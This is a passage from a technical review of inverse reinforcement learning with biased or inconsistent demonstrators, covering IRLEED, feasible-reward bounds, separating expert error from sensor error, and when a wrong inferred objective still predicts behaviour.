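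probability of a ∝ exp(βᵢ Q(s, a)), with Q computed from θ + εᵢ.

IRLEED requires each demonstration to be labelled with the demonstrator who gave it. It estimates θ and every bias εᵢ and βᵢ together by maximum likelihood. If every εᵢ is 0 and every βᵢ is 1, it reduces to ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, whose policy can only match the demonstrators' average performance. In a grid world where the demonstrators visited one corner too often, ordinary IRL overestimated that corner's reward, and IRLEED removed this error.

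Adding the same amount to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves the predictions unchanged. The likelihood therefore has no unique solution, and Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. They penalise large biases, which in effect places θ near the middle of what the demonstrators seem to want. This works if their biases roughly cancel, but three demonstrators who all make 80% of the optimal move would look like three experts with a smaller q.

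The grid-world tests met this condition, because the experimenters drew the biases from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each test used five demonstrators with 40 runs each. Over 121 combinations of bias and consistency, IRLEED's policy did 30.3% better on average than ordinary IRL's. In a simulated lunar landing with biased and inconsistent demonstrators, IRLEED earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 times for the same algorithm without the skill model.

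Beliaev and Pedarsani also added human recordings to simulated expert play in two Atari games. This raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert, while the scores of the algorithm without the skill model barely changed. But the human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, so the gain may partly reflect better handling of mismatched images. Outside the grid world, they did not check the inferred rewards, and none of the experiments isolated the effect of new starting states.

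IRLEED is designed to find a better policy than the demonstrators'. Predicting what a particular demonstrator will do from a new starting state also requires that person's εᵢ and βᵢ, because a driver with a mistaken preference will probably still have it at the next junction.

### Declaring limits instead of modelling mistakes

The feasible-reward method of Kim and colleagues, introduced in the section on general decision problems, requires only an upper limit on each demonstrator's loss, not a model of their mistakes. For the 80% expert, the true loss from x = 1 is 0.054. Setting the limit at 0.06 keeps every q from 0.15 to 1.04. This range is wide, but it includes the true value, which the assumption of exact optimality excluded.

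Two poor demonstrators can together reveal a good policy. Suppose a trip passes two junctions, each with a shortcut worth 1. Driver A knows only the first shortcut and driver B only the second, so each loses 1. Across their pooled trips, the drivers take each shortcut half the time, so maximum-entropy IRL assigns both shortcuts a value of zero. If we instead require only that each driver loses at most 1, neither shortcut can be worth more than 1, but both could still be worth zero. Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by picking the one that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy known to be worse. If the baseline misses both shortcuts, this method correctly values each at 1. A baseline that tossed a coin at each junction would do as well as the two drivers on average, so it would not help choose between the rewards.

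One of their theorems bounds the error when some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally. For any reward in the feasible set, the truly optimal policy loses at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d and d* are the shares of discounted time that the mixture and the optimal policy spend on each state-action pair, and ε is the mixture's average limit. A second theorem covers cases like the two drivers, where nobody is close to optimal but each bad reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit.

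They tested the second case in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how much the truly optimal policy lost under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for maximum-entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The experiment did not test new starting states, because demonstrations could start in any cell, chosen uniformly at random.

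A language-model experiment had the same design, with five demonstrators who each knew one arithmetic tool. The inferred objective ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, below the 50% a constant reward would achieve.

The recordings alone can't show whether a limit is too low. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

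### Telling expert error from sensor error

Both IRLEED and the feasible-reward method attribute odd behaviour to the demonstrator, so an analyst needs to know whether the sensor is to blame. A longer record can help, because the expert responds to its own errors and not to the sensor's. In the table of data defects in the first section, both kinds of error gave a reading of 0.450 at step 1 instead of 0.382. Subtracting 0.382 times the previous reading from each later one gives:

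| Cause | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | 0.068 | −0.026 | 0 |
| Expert error | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |

A sensor error affects two neighbouring entries with opposite signs, because the next position does not follow from the false reading. Over many runs, the average product of neighbouring entries is −0.382σ² for independent sensor errors with variance σ², and zero for independent expert errors. The analyst can also estimate the 0.382 without bias by dividing the average of y₀y₂ by the average of y₀y₁, where the y's are the readings.

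If the log includes exact actions, the dynamics provide a simpler check. The cart's position changes by exactly u, so any difference between u and the change in the readings comes from the sensor.

When only positions are recorded, the test depends on the expert's errors being independent. An expert who stopped at 0.450 and then made a slightly larger move to reach 0.146 would leave the same record as the faulty sensor. A consistent error, such as always making 80% of the move, cannot be detected from the positions.

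### When a wrong objective still predicts well

Skalse and Abate wrote their papers mainly for people who want to learn the expert's true preferences. They accept that for imitation, the inferred preferences can be wrong if they help to reproduce the behaviour. They also call it trivial to extend their guarantees to new starting states, because two rewards with the same optimal policies from one set of starting states have the same optimal policies from any other. This relies on their assumptions that every state is reachable from the original starting states and that the analyst knows the expert's whole policy.

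Under those assumptions, even a badly wrong model of the expert can predict perfectly. Any policy that gives every action some probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward. An analyst who puts no restrictions on the reward can therefore always find one that fits, and solving the problem again with that reward returns the same policy in every state. But this analyst doesn't need a reward to predict behaviour, because the policy already specifies it.

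The evidence is mixed on whether a wrong model can predict behaviour in states that the data do not cover. In the pendulum test of Wang and colleagues, which was only a single run, the inferred cost beat direct imitation from a new start even with slightly wrong dynamics. But the open-loop model of two interacting drivers predicted worse from new starts than the feedback model that matched how they behaved. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

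How far a wrong objective can be trusted depends partly on whether the expert makes the same kind of error everywhere. An expert who always makes 80% of the optimal move is predictable from every start, but one who is weak only when pushing left is predictable only from starts to the right of the mark. Recordings that begin on the right are identical for the two experts, but a single exact run from the left would distinguish them.
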